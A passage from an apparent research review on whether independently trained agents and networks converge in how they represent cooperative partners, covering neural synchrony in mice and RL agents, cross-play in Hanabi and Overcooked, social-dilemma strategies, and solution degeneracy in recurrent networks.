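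Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that even blind agents develop internal representations of their partners. But their evidence here is the soup counts, which don't show what the agents store. Each of the six test partners acted at random either at most 10% of the time or at least 90% of the time, so a single bit, "reliable" or "unreliable", would be enough to adapt to them. An agent might not even need that bit if it followed a rule such as fetching ingredients itself whenever it tries to collect soup and gets none.

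None of the three experiments involves a social dilemma. A slow partner in this kitchen is less able to contribute but no less willing. Both players also receive the same reward for every soup, so the partner's payoff always equals the agent's own, and no probe could distinguish an agent that encodes its partner's welfare from one that encodes only its own success.

### Two networks that move together

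In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues recorded neurons in pairs of mice as they interacted freely. They recorded both mice at once, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in social behaviour, and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains.

Let *x*(*t*) be the list of neuron activities in the first brain at time *t*, and *y*(*t*) the list in the second. Partial least squares correlation first computes the covariance between every neuron in one brain and every neuron in the other, which gives a table C. It then finds two lists of weights, *u* and *v*, each of unit length, that make the covariance between *u* · *x*(*t*) and *v* · *y*(*t*) as large as possible. Each later pair of lists also maximises this covariance, but with weights at right angles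 to those in the earlier pairs. The singular value decomposition of C gives all the pairs at once.

Some of these pairs will covary by chance. To find out which pairs covary reliably, Zhang and colleagues shifted one brain's recording in time relative to the other's by 10,000 random amounts. They tested the pairs in order, starting with the strongest, and kept a pair only if its covariance and its correlation both exceeded 97.5% of the values from the shifted recordings. They stopped at the first pair that failed. They call the pairs they kept *shared neural dimensions*.

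Mice had several shared dimensions when they could interact and none when a solid divider separated them. The shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other neurons, but only about 5% in glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite them.

The researchers then trained ten pairs of artificial agents from different seeds. In each pair, an explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles on a ten-by-ten grid, and a chaser earned reward for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units and could see the other only when it was nearby. Agents in control pairs earned no reward for collisions and could not see each other.

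A decoder could detect from the internal state of an agent trained to interact whether a collision was happening and whether the partner was approaching or escaping. It could not do this for the control agents. The interacting pairs also had more shared dimensions than the control pairs. The control pairs had almost none even when the researchers let them see each other, so seeing the same things does not explain the difference.

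Zhang and colleagues removed the top ten shared dimensions from the chaser's internal state just before the network chose an action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of other activity had no significant effect.

### Why synchrony is not convergence

Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared dynamics are a "fundamental, generalizable property of interacting neural systems". That may well be true, but they measured synchrony, and a simple case shows why synchrony can occur without a common encoding.

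The distance between the chaser and the explorer is a single number that affects them both. Call it *s*(*t*). Suppose the chaser's state is *s*(*t*) times some direction *u*, plus activity unrelated to the explorer's, and the explorer's state is *s*(*t*) times a direction *v*, plus unrelated activity of its own. Then

C = var(*s*) · *uv*ᵀ,

and the method returns *u* and *v* as a pair of shared dimensions. It does so whatever *u* and *v* are. The chaser could keep the distance in a single unit while the explorer spread it over 200, and the result would be just as strong. The method fits the two lists of weights separately and never asks whether they are alike.

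Conversely, two networks can encode everything in the same way and show no synchrony. Suppose a researcher copies a trained chaser and lets the original and the copy chase different explorers in separate games. The networks are identical, but the distances in the two games vary independently, so C is zero apart from noise, and the method finds no shared dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues found a result of this second kind in mice. The correlation in average activity between mice from different pairs was not significantly above chance. They rightly take this as evidence that the correlation between partners depends on direct interaction. But it doesn't show whether the mice's representations converged. Mice from different pairs had different sessions, so their activity at a given second would be unrelated even if every mouse brain encoded its partner identically.

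The removal experiment is good evidence that the chaser uses what it encodes about the explorer, but it doesn't show that the correlation between the two networks is useful in itself. The researchers altered only the chaser. The top shared dimension carries more information about the partner's behaviour than the chaser's activity does overall, so removing the shared dimensions takes away some of the chaser's information about the explorer. With less information about where the explorer is, the chaser will catch it less often.

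One analysis compares the weights themselves, but within a single brain. The researchers followed the same neurons in a mouse as it met two different partners. In GABAergic neurons, the weights for the strongest shared dimension were more alike across the two meetings than chance would predict, so a mouse partly reuses the same neurons for different partners. This comparison relies on having the same neurons in both meetings, whereas two mice or two separately trained networks have no given one-to-one match between their neurons.

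The ten pairs of agents could still support a test of convergence, because they are ten independent runs. A researcher would need to replay one set of recorded chases to all ten chasers and compare their states. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the chasers would agree in some ways and differ in others. The chasers did not all encode the explorer equally strongly, and those whose activity depended more on its behaviour collided with it more often. But chasers encoded their partners more strongly than explorers did, even when the researchers changed the reward values. An agent's role therefore has a repeatable effect on how much it encodes about its partner, but it is still unknown whether two chasers encode this information in a similar format.

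### A social dilemma among the extra tasks

The Coins game, one of the additional tasks in the *Nature* study, is close to the missing experiment. A red agent and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid and pick up red and blue coins. Each coin earns its collector 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. If both agents pick up every coin they can reach, about half the coins they take are the wrong colour, and the penalties cancel the gains. If each takes only its own colour, both gain points. Zhang and colleagues describe the game as a spatial version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They note that agents with ordinary training usually fail to cooperate and pick up any available coin.

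In Coins, contribution history would naturally mean how often the partner has left the agent's coins alone, and partner welfare would mean the partner's score. The researchers found shared dimensions in Coins and in their other extra tasks, but this result again measures synchrony and doesn't show whether either agent keeps track of the coins it has lost. Training a probe for the number of lost coins on agents that had learned to cooperate, and then comparing several such agents, would test for convergence more directly than any result so far.

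Language models can show synchrony too. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured it during simulated social interactions. They found that it reflects how engaged the models are with each other and whether their activity is aligned in time, and correlates strongly with how well they perform socially. Synchrony would be expected to depend on timing, whereas a shared way of encoding a conversation would remain even if the two models read the transcript on different days. Potter and colleagues' comparison of language models is closer to a test of convergence in this respect, because the models processed the same texts separately.

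### Waiting for a partner

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), from the same laboratories, also covers both mice and artificial agents. Two mice were separated by a transparent divider with holes. They received water only if each poked its nose into a port within 3 seconds of the other, a limit that fell to 0.75 seconds by the end of training. About three-quarters of the pairs learned to do this more often than chance. They did much worse with an opaque divider, so they were relying on information about each other.

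The artificial version used ten pairs of agents on a grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent had to reach its own "nose-poke" tile within two steps of its partner and then go to a "water" tile. The tiles moved after every success, so the agents couldn't learn a fixed rhythm. They first learned to collect water alone and then to coordinate. Agents trained without information about their partner's position never learned to cooperate.

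The mice and the agents both learned to wait for their partners. A mouse that arrived first often stayed near the port without poking until its partner came. An agent whose partner was far from its tile paused or stepped back. Waiting was associated with success in both mice and agents.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in each network or brain they could attribute to the partner's position alone. They fitted the activity using both players' positions, scrambled the timing of the partner's positions, and took the loss of fit as the partner's unique share. In the mice, they recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in social decisions. The partner's unique share was much larger with the transparent divider than with the opaque one. The fraction of neurons that tracked the partner's position fell by 76% when the divider was opaque, compared with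 23% for neurons that tracked the mouse's own position. In the agents, the partner's share was larger after they had learned to cooperate than when each was working alone. The agents received their partner's coordinates in both phases, so the input alone can't explain the increase.

### Hold and proceed

The most detailed findings concern two kinds of unit in the agents' networks. Both respond to how far each agent is from its own nose-poke tile. The activity of a "hold" unit follows the difference between the two distances and is highest when the agent is close and its partner is far away. The activity of a "proceed" unit follows both distances and is highest when both agents are close.

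Jiang and colleagues switched off up to 40 units of one kind at a time. With proceed units off, the agents made 73% fewer pokes. With hold units off, they poked about as often as before but missed more, because they no longer waited for each other. Switching off either kind reduced the number of successes, while switching off random units had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a general loss of performance would be, because switching off each kind caused a different failure that matches what those units respond to.

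Even so, two units with the same label may not be doing the same thing, because the researchers classified units by correlation. If *d* and *d*′ vary independently and by equal amounts, a unit that follows only the partner's distance has a correlation of 0.71 with the difference *d*′ − *d*, which is easily high enough for the unit to count as a hold unit. One agent might compute the difference, while another might keep the two distances in separate units and combine them only when choosing an action. Both would appear to have hold units, even though they store the information differently.

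### Is the likeness between mice and agents a measurement?

In the article's summary, Jiang and colleagues describe a "remarkable convergence" between activity in the mouse cortex and in the artificial networks. They propose that any intelligent system needs the principles behind this convergence to cooperate in real time. But they don't report a common score, such as RSA or CKA, for how similarly a mouse and an agent represent the same situations. Their evidence for convergence is that mice and agents both encode the partner's position, learn to wait, and cooperate less when the researchers disrupt the relevant activity.

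Some of these parallels are closer than others. The researchers calculated the partner's unique share in much the same way for mice and agents, but for comparison they hid the partner from the mice and made it irrelevant to the agents. Cooperation also reduced the share of the agents' activity that depended on their own position, whereas in the mice that share did not differ significantly between the two dividers. The article nevertheless calls the two sets of results consistent.

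The researchers studied hold and proceed decisions with different methods in the mice and the agents. In the mice, decoders predicted the upcoming decision from the combined activity of many neurons. In the agents, the researchers identified individual units whose activity correlated with distances. They could switch off those units in the agents, but in the mice they silenced the whole area, and they say the causal role of specific representations there remains to be tested.

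One would also expect parallels of this kind from the task alone. A player who succeeds only by poking at the same time as its partner has to respond to where the partner is and behave differently when the partner is near than when it is far away. Any brain or network that solves the task will carry this information. To test whether mice and agents also represent it in the same format, one could divide each distance into near, middle and far, average the activity for each of the nine combinations, and compare a mouse's averages with an agent's by RSA. Comparing mice with each other in the same way would show how high a good match could score.

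The agents may not be independent, which complicates comparing them with each other. After the cooperative stage, they went through another in which they trained with members of other pairs and changed partners every episode. This stage succeeded in teaching them to cooperate with partners they had never met. But each agent's learning now depended on the other agents in its pool, so any similarity between the networks after this stage could be due to contact. A test of convergence would need copies of the networks from before this stage.

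The variable is also very different from contribution history. An agent receives its partner's current position at every step, so it doesn't need to remember what the partner did earlier, and a successful trial rewards both players. The study comes closest to examining partner welfare in a test where one mouse drank freely beforehand. That mouse was no longer thirsty and poked much less, so its partner missed rewards. Recording from the thirsty mouse in such a test might show whether its brain registers that its partner no longer needs water.

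### Where a partner is heading

A smaller experiment shows that a variable can be easy to read but hard to manipulate. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) trained two agents to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors, with a penalty for colliding. Neither agent knew the other's goal. A linear probe on one agent's internal state predicted the partner's corridor no better than chance at the start of an episode, but its accuracy reached 75.5% by step 4 and was higher at step 5.

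Some of the probe's accuracy may come directly from the input. As the partner moves towards a corridor, its position reveals its destination, and the network's internal state in this experiment is a grid that matches the map. A probe could therefore predict the destination quite well from the partner's position alone, even if the agent had inferred nothing about where the partner was going. A fairer test would measure whether the internal state predicts the corridor better than the partner's current position does.

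Cao also tried to change the agent's behavior by adding the probe's direction for a given corridor to the agent's internal state during an episode. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action but not its route. Of the directions for the three corridors, only the one for the right corridor produced a larger shift than a random direction did, by a factor of 1.35. Cao suggests that the policy uses a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's corridor. If so, the agent may still use information about its partner in a way the probe did not detect.

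A single network controlled both agents, which Cao recognises as a serious confound. The shared network also rules out any test of convergence between the two, since agents with identical weights encode things alike by construction. Cao then studied ready-made Overcooked agents, whose internal state is a flat list of 64 numbers with no link to places on the map. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but without that link Cao could not tell what the agent had misperceived. Methods that depend on one architecture's layout will be of little use for comparing agents across architectures.

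The table covers the four experiments with reinforcement learning agents.

| Study | What the agents encode about a partner | Independent training runs | Encodings compared across runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Speed at two tasks | Five per layout, of which the researchers kept the best | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Approach, escape and collisions | Ten pairs | No, only activity within each pair |
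| Jiang and colleagues | Position relative to its goal | Ten pairs, which later trained with each other | No |
| Cao | Choice of corridor | Not stated | No |

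## Do separate training runs settle on the same ways of cooperating?

Researchers have rarely compared how separately trained agents encode their partners, but they often compare how such agents behave. They usually pair agents from different runs and test whether the agents do as well together as with their training partners.

### When two solutions are equally good

Suppose a prize is in either the left or the right box. One player sees where it is and lights a red or a blue lamp. The other sees only the lamp and opens a box, and both score 1 point if the prize is inside. Red can mean "left" and blue "right", or the reverse. Both conventions work every time and nothing in the game favours either, so chance events early in training decide which one a run settles on.

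If half of all runs settle on each convention, agents from two randomly chosen runs will average 0.5 points, no better than guessing. With *n* lamps and *n* boxes, there are *n*! perfect conventions. If two runs settle on conventions at random, they will agree about one lamp on average, whatever *n* is, so their agents will average 1/*n* points.

*Cross-play* is the practice of pairing agents from separate runs in this way. Let J(*i*, *j*) be the expected score when the first player comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*. The cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 is the average over both seatings,

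XP = ½ [J(1, 2) + J(2, 1)],

and researchers compare it with the *self-play* scores J(1, 1) and J(2, 2).

If two agents do well in self-play and badly in cross-play, they have probably learned to interpret the same acts differently. Measures of representational similarity can miss this difference. If each receiver in the lamp game stores 1 when it expects the prize on the left and 0 when it expects it on the right, receivers with opposite conventions are in opposite states after a red lamp. Their CKA is still 1, because reversing an axis does not change the distances between states.

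A good cross-play score is weaker evidence of how the agents work internally. For example, toy agents A and B have different memories, but they will cooperate with each other in every round if both start by cooperating.

### Colour codes in Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, for at most 25 points. A player can give a hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The rules allow at most 29 hints per game, too few to identify every card, so strong teams give hints extra meanings.

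*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found that runs with similar scores could use quite different codes. One agent trained with a method called ACHA used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The ten best ACHA agents each scored at least 20 in two-player self-play, but scores fell sharply when they were paired with one another (cross-play), in some cases to almost zero. The scoring rule exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero.

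Runs of another method, Rainbow, mostly learned the same strategy, in which a rank hint usually meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that remembering only the last action left Rainbow agents few possible strategies, and that early failures may have given every run nearly the same starting point. Agreement that comes from a short memory is of little use for contribution history, since an agent that remembers only one action can't keep a count of contributions.

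*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced Other-Play, a method meant to remove arbitrary codes during training. It relabels the game at random for each player without changing the rules. In Hanabi, it shuffles the names of the colours, so a code that depends on particular colours fails even between agents that train together. Training maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings φ, rather than J(π₁, π₂), where J is the score of two policies playing together.

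In a simple game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, so agents from two separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play settles on the 0.9 lever, the only one that a player can single out without a prior agreement. Other-Play couldn't help in the lamp game, where nothing distinguishes the two lamps.

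In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained twelve networks with each method, using four architectures and three seeds. Their starting point was SAD, then the leading reinforcement learning method for the game:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

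All four methods look equally good in self-play. In one pair of SAD agents, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Other-Play discouraged such colour-specific codes but still allowed those that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card". Among SAD agents with Other-Play, those with the simplest architecture worked together almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

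The auxiliary task trained each network to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown, and this alone raised cross-play scores by 15 points. Requiring agents to represent the same facts about the game seems to have made their behaviour more compatible. An experimenter could also train agents to predict a partner's contributions, but agreement between runs would then not be evidence that this variable is a natural one for agents to represent.

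The problem also occurs outside Hanabi. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested five learning algorithms on simulated battles and a predator–prey game. Teams that had trained together generally outscored teams that combined agents from different seeds of the same algorithm.

### Unfamiliar situations

Cross-play can fail for reasons other than a clash of conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two: an agent may be bad at the game, or a new partner may lead it into situations it never met in training.

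They illustrate the second with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can tell which she saw. The two players need no convention, but agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

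Unfamiliar situations also explain most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the original Overcooked benchmark, a cooperative kitchen game. In one layout, agents scored 163 when paired with themselves (self-play) and 59 when paired with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Gessler and colleagues then started training episodes from situations that had come up in games between different agents, but still trained each agent only with itself. Self-play rose to 184 and cross-play to 140. The runs were no longer strictly independent, since each one learned from situations that the others had helped create.

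OvercookedV2 adds hidden information. In one kitchen, only one player can see which recipe to cook. That player can press a button to reveal it to its partner, for a small penalty. Agents trained in self-play avoid the penalty by using private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs. The wider range of starting situations raised the second score only to −17, because the conventions from different runs conflict.

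Another kitchen has no button, but the ingredient the informed player puts in the pot is a clue to the recipe. The wider range of starting situations helped much more there, raising cross-play from 36 to 112. This may be because an act that is part of the recipe can be understood without a code. In a larger kitchen of the same type, however, cross-play rose only from 40 to 60.

### Does agreement survive a change of design?

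Most cross-play studies change only the random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents also work together when their implementations differ as those of separate programmers might. The researchers made 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game with hidden cards, and ran each with eight seeds. The implementations varied in network type, learning-rate schedule, weight initialisation and other details. Among the eleven that played well enough to keep, pairs of agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different ones averaged 4.85.

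This result is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of designs. Networks without memory never played well enough, so all the remaining networks were recurrent, of two closely related types. Every agent also played the same game and used the same base algorithm and coordination method.

Wolski and colleagues note that cross-play scores in Yokai tend to fall into separate clusters, as one would expect if runs settle on a few different conventions. Equal averages do not mean that the agents had converged on one way of playing. They show only that changing the implementation did not add to the disagreement that already existed between seeds.

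### Common conventions and rare ones

A cross-play score doesn't show which conventions two agents share. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for conventions in Hanabi by calculating how often each play should fail if hints carry only their literal meaning. The *convention gap* is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. For the most advanced agents they studied, playing a card straight after a colour hint should have failed 41.1% of the time but failed 0.8% of the time, so the agents evidently took the hint to mean more than the card's colour.

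The agents came from off-belief learning, which trains them in levels. The first level learns to take hints literally, and each later level learns to interpret hints as coming from the level before. Fukushima and Puphal compared five seeds at each of levels 2 to 5 in the ten situations with the largest gaps. The seeds differed little in common situations, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points beyond sampling noise. All the large differences were in situations that made up at most 0.87% of plays. In one of these, the gap ranged from 13.9 points in one seed to 44.8 in another.

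Two agents could have equal gaps but use different codes, so the comparison also needs cross-play. When Fukushima and Puphal paired every level-4 seed with every level-5 seed, the 25 combinations averaged 23.80 points with a standard deviation of only 0.30. The agents seem to share most of their conventions, probably in part because every run builds on the same literal reading of hints.

Agents trained from different seeds agreed with each other but still left out something that people do. Experienced players often hint at one card to tell a partner to play a different one. After a colour hint of this kind, the convention gap was 61.3 points for human players and 13.7 for level-5 agents, which rarely made such plays. The human players came from a community that teaches its conventions. Separate runs of one recipe can therefore produce agents that agree with each other but haven't learned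 all the conventions that people use.

### Agents that start with something in common

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, report almost perfect agreement between runs. They took a driving policy that imitated human drivers in one city and adapted it to another through self-play in simulation. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting policies. At one late stage of the Boston-to-Singapore training, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time both in self-play and in cross-play, where policies from different runs drove together.

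Wang and colleagues credit the human driving policy, since every run started from it and training penalised departures from it. The map also fixes which side of the road to use, the most obvious arbitrary choice. But the test may have been too easy to reveal conflicts between runs with different habits about who gives way. The typical test scene had only three vehicles, and even before adaptation, failures involving a collision made up just 3.9% of episodes.

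*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test using coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. The agents wrote policies for OvercookedV2, Yokai and Hanabi. Each run had its own workspace, a differently worded prompt and up to two hours. In the kitchen where ordinary self-play agents' scores had fallen from 154 to −55, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own copies and 137 with programs from its other runs.

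Programs written by different models were compatible too. In the OvercookedV2 and Yokai settings that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs of programs from different models scored higher than pairs of agents produced by the same earlier method. But in a kitchen where partners have to work out a code during play, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with copies of themselves and 120 with each other. In standard Hanabi, no coding agent averaged more than 19.5 in cross-play between its own runs, whereas the best trained networks scored above 24.

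The instructions also mattered. Chirra and colleagues told the coding agents to write programs that would work with independently written partners. When they asked only for a high self-play score, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores widened as models became more capable. Capable systems can evidently find both private codes and widely compatible ones, and choose between them according to their aim. The models' shared knowledge from pretraining may also have helped their programs work together.

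These programs make encodings unusually easy to study because they keep their memory in variables that a person can read. Chirra and colleagues found programs that model their partner's behaviour, detect when it departs from a convention and then try to establish a new one. Researchers could directly compare what such programs record about a partner.

### What this predicts for social dilemmas

Runs disagree most when they have to choose between equally good options and only convention gives a signal its meaning. Cooperation and defection are not interchangeable in this way, because swapping their names would change the payoff table, and an agent can tell from its own reward what its partner did. We should therefore not expect one run to treat as generous what another treats as selfish. Runs that track contributions at all will probably agree on which actions count as contributions.

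They may still disagree about what to do with the record. One run might learn tit for tat and another win–stay, lose–shift, a well-known strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Both start by cooperating. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run average per player is:

| Pair | No mistakes | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
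| Two tit-for-tat players | 3 | 2.5 |
| Two win–stay, lose–shift players | 3 | 3 |
| One of each | 3 | 2 |

Without mistakes, tit for tat and win–stay, lose–shift cooperate perfectly with each other, so cross-play doesn't distinguish them. After a single mistake, the mixed pair repeats a three-step cycle and never returns to mutual cooperation. The strategies also use different information, since tit for tat depends on the partner's last move and win–stay, lose–shift depends only on whether the two players' last moves matched. If the pattern Fukushima and Puphal found in Hanabi carries over, cooperative runs will vary most in how they encode such rare mistakes. Cifuentes's results on transducers also suggest this.

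Runs probably differ more in whether they learn to cooperate than in how they cooperate. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) notes that self-play can end in mutual defection or in some form of conditional cooperation, and that often more starting points lead to defection than to cooperation. In its experiments with strategies that remember one round, cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the better move whatever the other player did, so that there was no longer a dilemma.

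Separate training runs may settle on different outcomes even when an outside agent encourages cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) added a planning agent that could reward or punish two learners collecting coins. The amount of cooperation varied substantially across five seeds, and some outcomes favoured one learner over the other.

Cross-play scores are hard to interpret when training runs reach different outcomes. Two agents that always defect score 1 per round with each other, so they look perfectly compatible even though neither needs any information about its partner. A tit-for-tat player paired with an agent that always defects also scores about 1 per round, but it has not misread its partner.

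Training with varied partners can make outcomes more uniform. Weis and colleagues found that a mix of partners led to cooperation under two different learning methods. In their account, varied partners first teach an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt within the game. This makes the agent open to extortion, in which a partner plays so that giving in is the agent's best reply. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Contribution history, or something close to it, should therefore be easier to find in these agents than in agents that met only one kind of partner.

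One experiment suggests that training runs can reach different outcomes even when their agents represent similar amounts of information about players' roles. In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), a team of Crewmates tries to finish its tasks and identify a hidden Impostor. Of ten runs, three ended with the Crewmates winning mainly by voting, two with the Crewmates winning mainly by finishing tasks, and five with the Impostor winning. The Crewmates learned to represent players' roles at different speeds, but by the end of training they did so about equally well in all three groups. However, training had directly rewarded their networks for representing those roles, so agents trained without that reward might differ more.

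## How much do the seed, task, learning method and architecture change what a network encodes?

No known study has varied these four factors one at a time in agents that have partners. The best available evidence comes from networks trained alone to remember signals, answer questions about a map, navigate a maze or predict how simulated objects will move.

Two of their tasks resemble what an agent does in a repeated game. In the *flip-flop* task, a network receives occasional signals of +1 or −1 on several channels and must keep reporting the latest signal on each, much as toy agent B stores its partner's last move. In the *integration* task, it receives a stream of noisy numbers and must report their running total, as an agent would when counting a partner's contributions.

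### Seed

In 2015, Li and colleagues coined the term "convergent learning" and found that image networks trained from different seeds shared some features but not others. Individual units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may represent the same subject with different numbers of units. If one uses six units for faces and the other five, one-to-one matching leaves one unit without a counterpart.

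In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) compared small reinforcement-learning networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. They reported that good agents had similar representations but made different decisions, while the reverse was true of bad agents. This is weak evidence about seeds, because they sampled the networks from a generative model of network weights instead of training each one independently. Their distance score also measures only how much worse units match when each must have its own counterpart, so two networks could score as nearly identical even if all their units matched poorly.

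Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), describe several tasks on which recurrent networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports structurally different solutions to one task, although the relative independence of the units behind the slow theta rhythm largely persisted across runs.

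In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found much more agreement between networks. They trained forty ordinary networks on each of three memory tasks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On the flip-flop and integration tasks, a linear map could predict any network's activity almost perfectly from any other's.

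The largest study is by Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for the variety of solutions among networks that do a task equally well. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped training once each network reached a set error. To compare two networks, they fitted a linear rule to each that predicts its next state from its recent ones. If A and B are the two rules, the distance between the networks is

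min ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.

Networks trained from different seeds were on average about ten times as far apart as two samples of activity from the same network, even on the flip-flop task, where Qian and Pehlevan found near-perfect agreement. The two results are compatible because Qian and Pehlevan allowed any linear map between states and ignored their order in time, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections and compared how one state leads to the next. Two agents could therefore hold information about a partner that can be translated from one agent to the other, and still update it differently.

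Networks trained from different seeds can also differ in ways that don't show up in their performance under training conditions. Huang and colleagues tested their networks on episodes or delays twice as long as in training, and found that networks with similar training error could perform quite differently. Agents that have played only 100-round games might likewise behave alike in those games but diverge in longer ones.

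### Why do seeds agree at all?

Agreement between seeds might mean that a task has only one good solution. Qian and Pehlevan tested this by searching for others. They trained a reference network normally, then trained a second network with a penalty that was larger the better a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. Before computing the penalty, they removed the part of each network's activity that directly drives the output, since any two successful networks must share it. They then trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

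They avoided CKA and RSA as the penalty because a network can push either score close to zero by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity, while keeping the old solution. Two agents that encode a partner identically but differ in everything else could also score close to zero by accident.

The search succeeded on all three tasks. An ordinary flip-flop network with three channels has eight stable states, one for each combination of latest signals, and moves between them when a signal arrives. The alternative networks did not rely on stable states, and their activity oscillated while they remembered the signals. In the integration task, a cue indicates which of two streams the network has to total. A linear probe read the cue accurately from the ordinary networks but less accurately from the first alternative, where only a nonlinear probe achieved comparable accuracy. An agent could similarly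 keep track of its partner in a way that linear probes mostly miss.

The ordinary networks usually did better than the alternatives under the conditions they had trained on. But on the third task, remembering an angle, the first alternative did significantly better than the ordinary networks when noise was high and the delay was long, and significantly worse when the delay was short. The second alternative did better under heavy noise on the integration task. With only one network of each kind per task, it is hard to know how typical these gains are, but they suggest that the seeds had not all converged on the best solution.

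A likelier explanation is that ordinary training favours small weights. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), Qian and Pehlevan analyse a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number steady along a single direction, and ordinary training from small starting weights finds much the same solution. The solution with the least total activity instead passes the number through a long chain of directions and amplifies it just before the network must output it.

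In a network with 100 units and a delay 10 times the units' natural time constant, holding a typical number at full strength requires 10 units of activity during the delay alone, while the theoretical minimum is 10/100, or 0.1. In the low-activity solutions, the most active directions are not the ones that most influence the output. CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions, so it could miss the ones that matter for behaviour.

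All the ordinary runs share this bias toward small weights, so their agreement results partly from how people train networks. It is an example of the convergence Kulveit describes, and it may not hold if people train networks differently.

### Task

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether learning more tasks makes networks more alike. Park trained transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two line segments between cities cross. The models saw each city only as a code number and never saw its coordinates. The coordinates were enough to answer all seven kinds of question, so two models could learn about the same world without sharing a task.

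Models each trained on one kind of question arranged the cities quite differently. Questions about distance produced thread-like structures, while questions about angles produced something closer to a flat map. Even models trained on the same task with different seeds could differ substantially. Among models with no task in common, Park found that average CKA was clearly higher when each model was trained on two tasks than when each was trained on one. In layers 4 to 6, it levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks, while in layer 3 it was still rising. Models trained on more tasks also differed less from seed to seed.

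The shared architecture and list of cities can't explain the increase, because the single-task models had them too. Better performance doesn't explain it either, since the single-task models in the comparison were already accurate. Park excluded the line-crossing task from the averages because models couldn't learn it alone, though they could when it was paired with any other task. The experiment used only three seeds and did not vary the architecture.

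Park presents the result as partial support for Huh and colleagues' explanation of convergence, that more tasks leave fewer workable representations. The toy agents show how this works. There are 15 ways to sort the four histories CC, CD, DC and DD into groups that an agent treats as the same:

| What the agent must be able to do | Workable groupings |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 15 |
| Play tit for tat | 4 |
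| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 5 |
| Play either rule on request | 2 |

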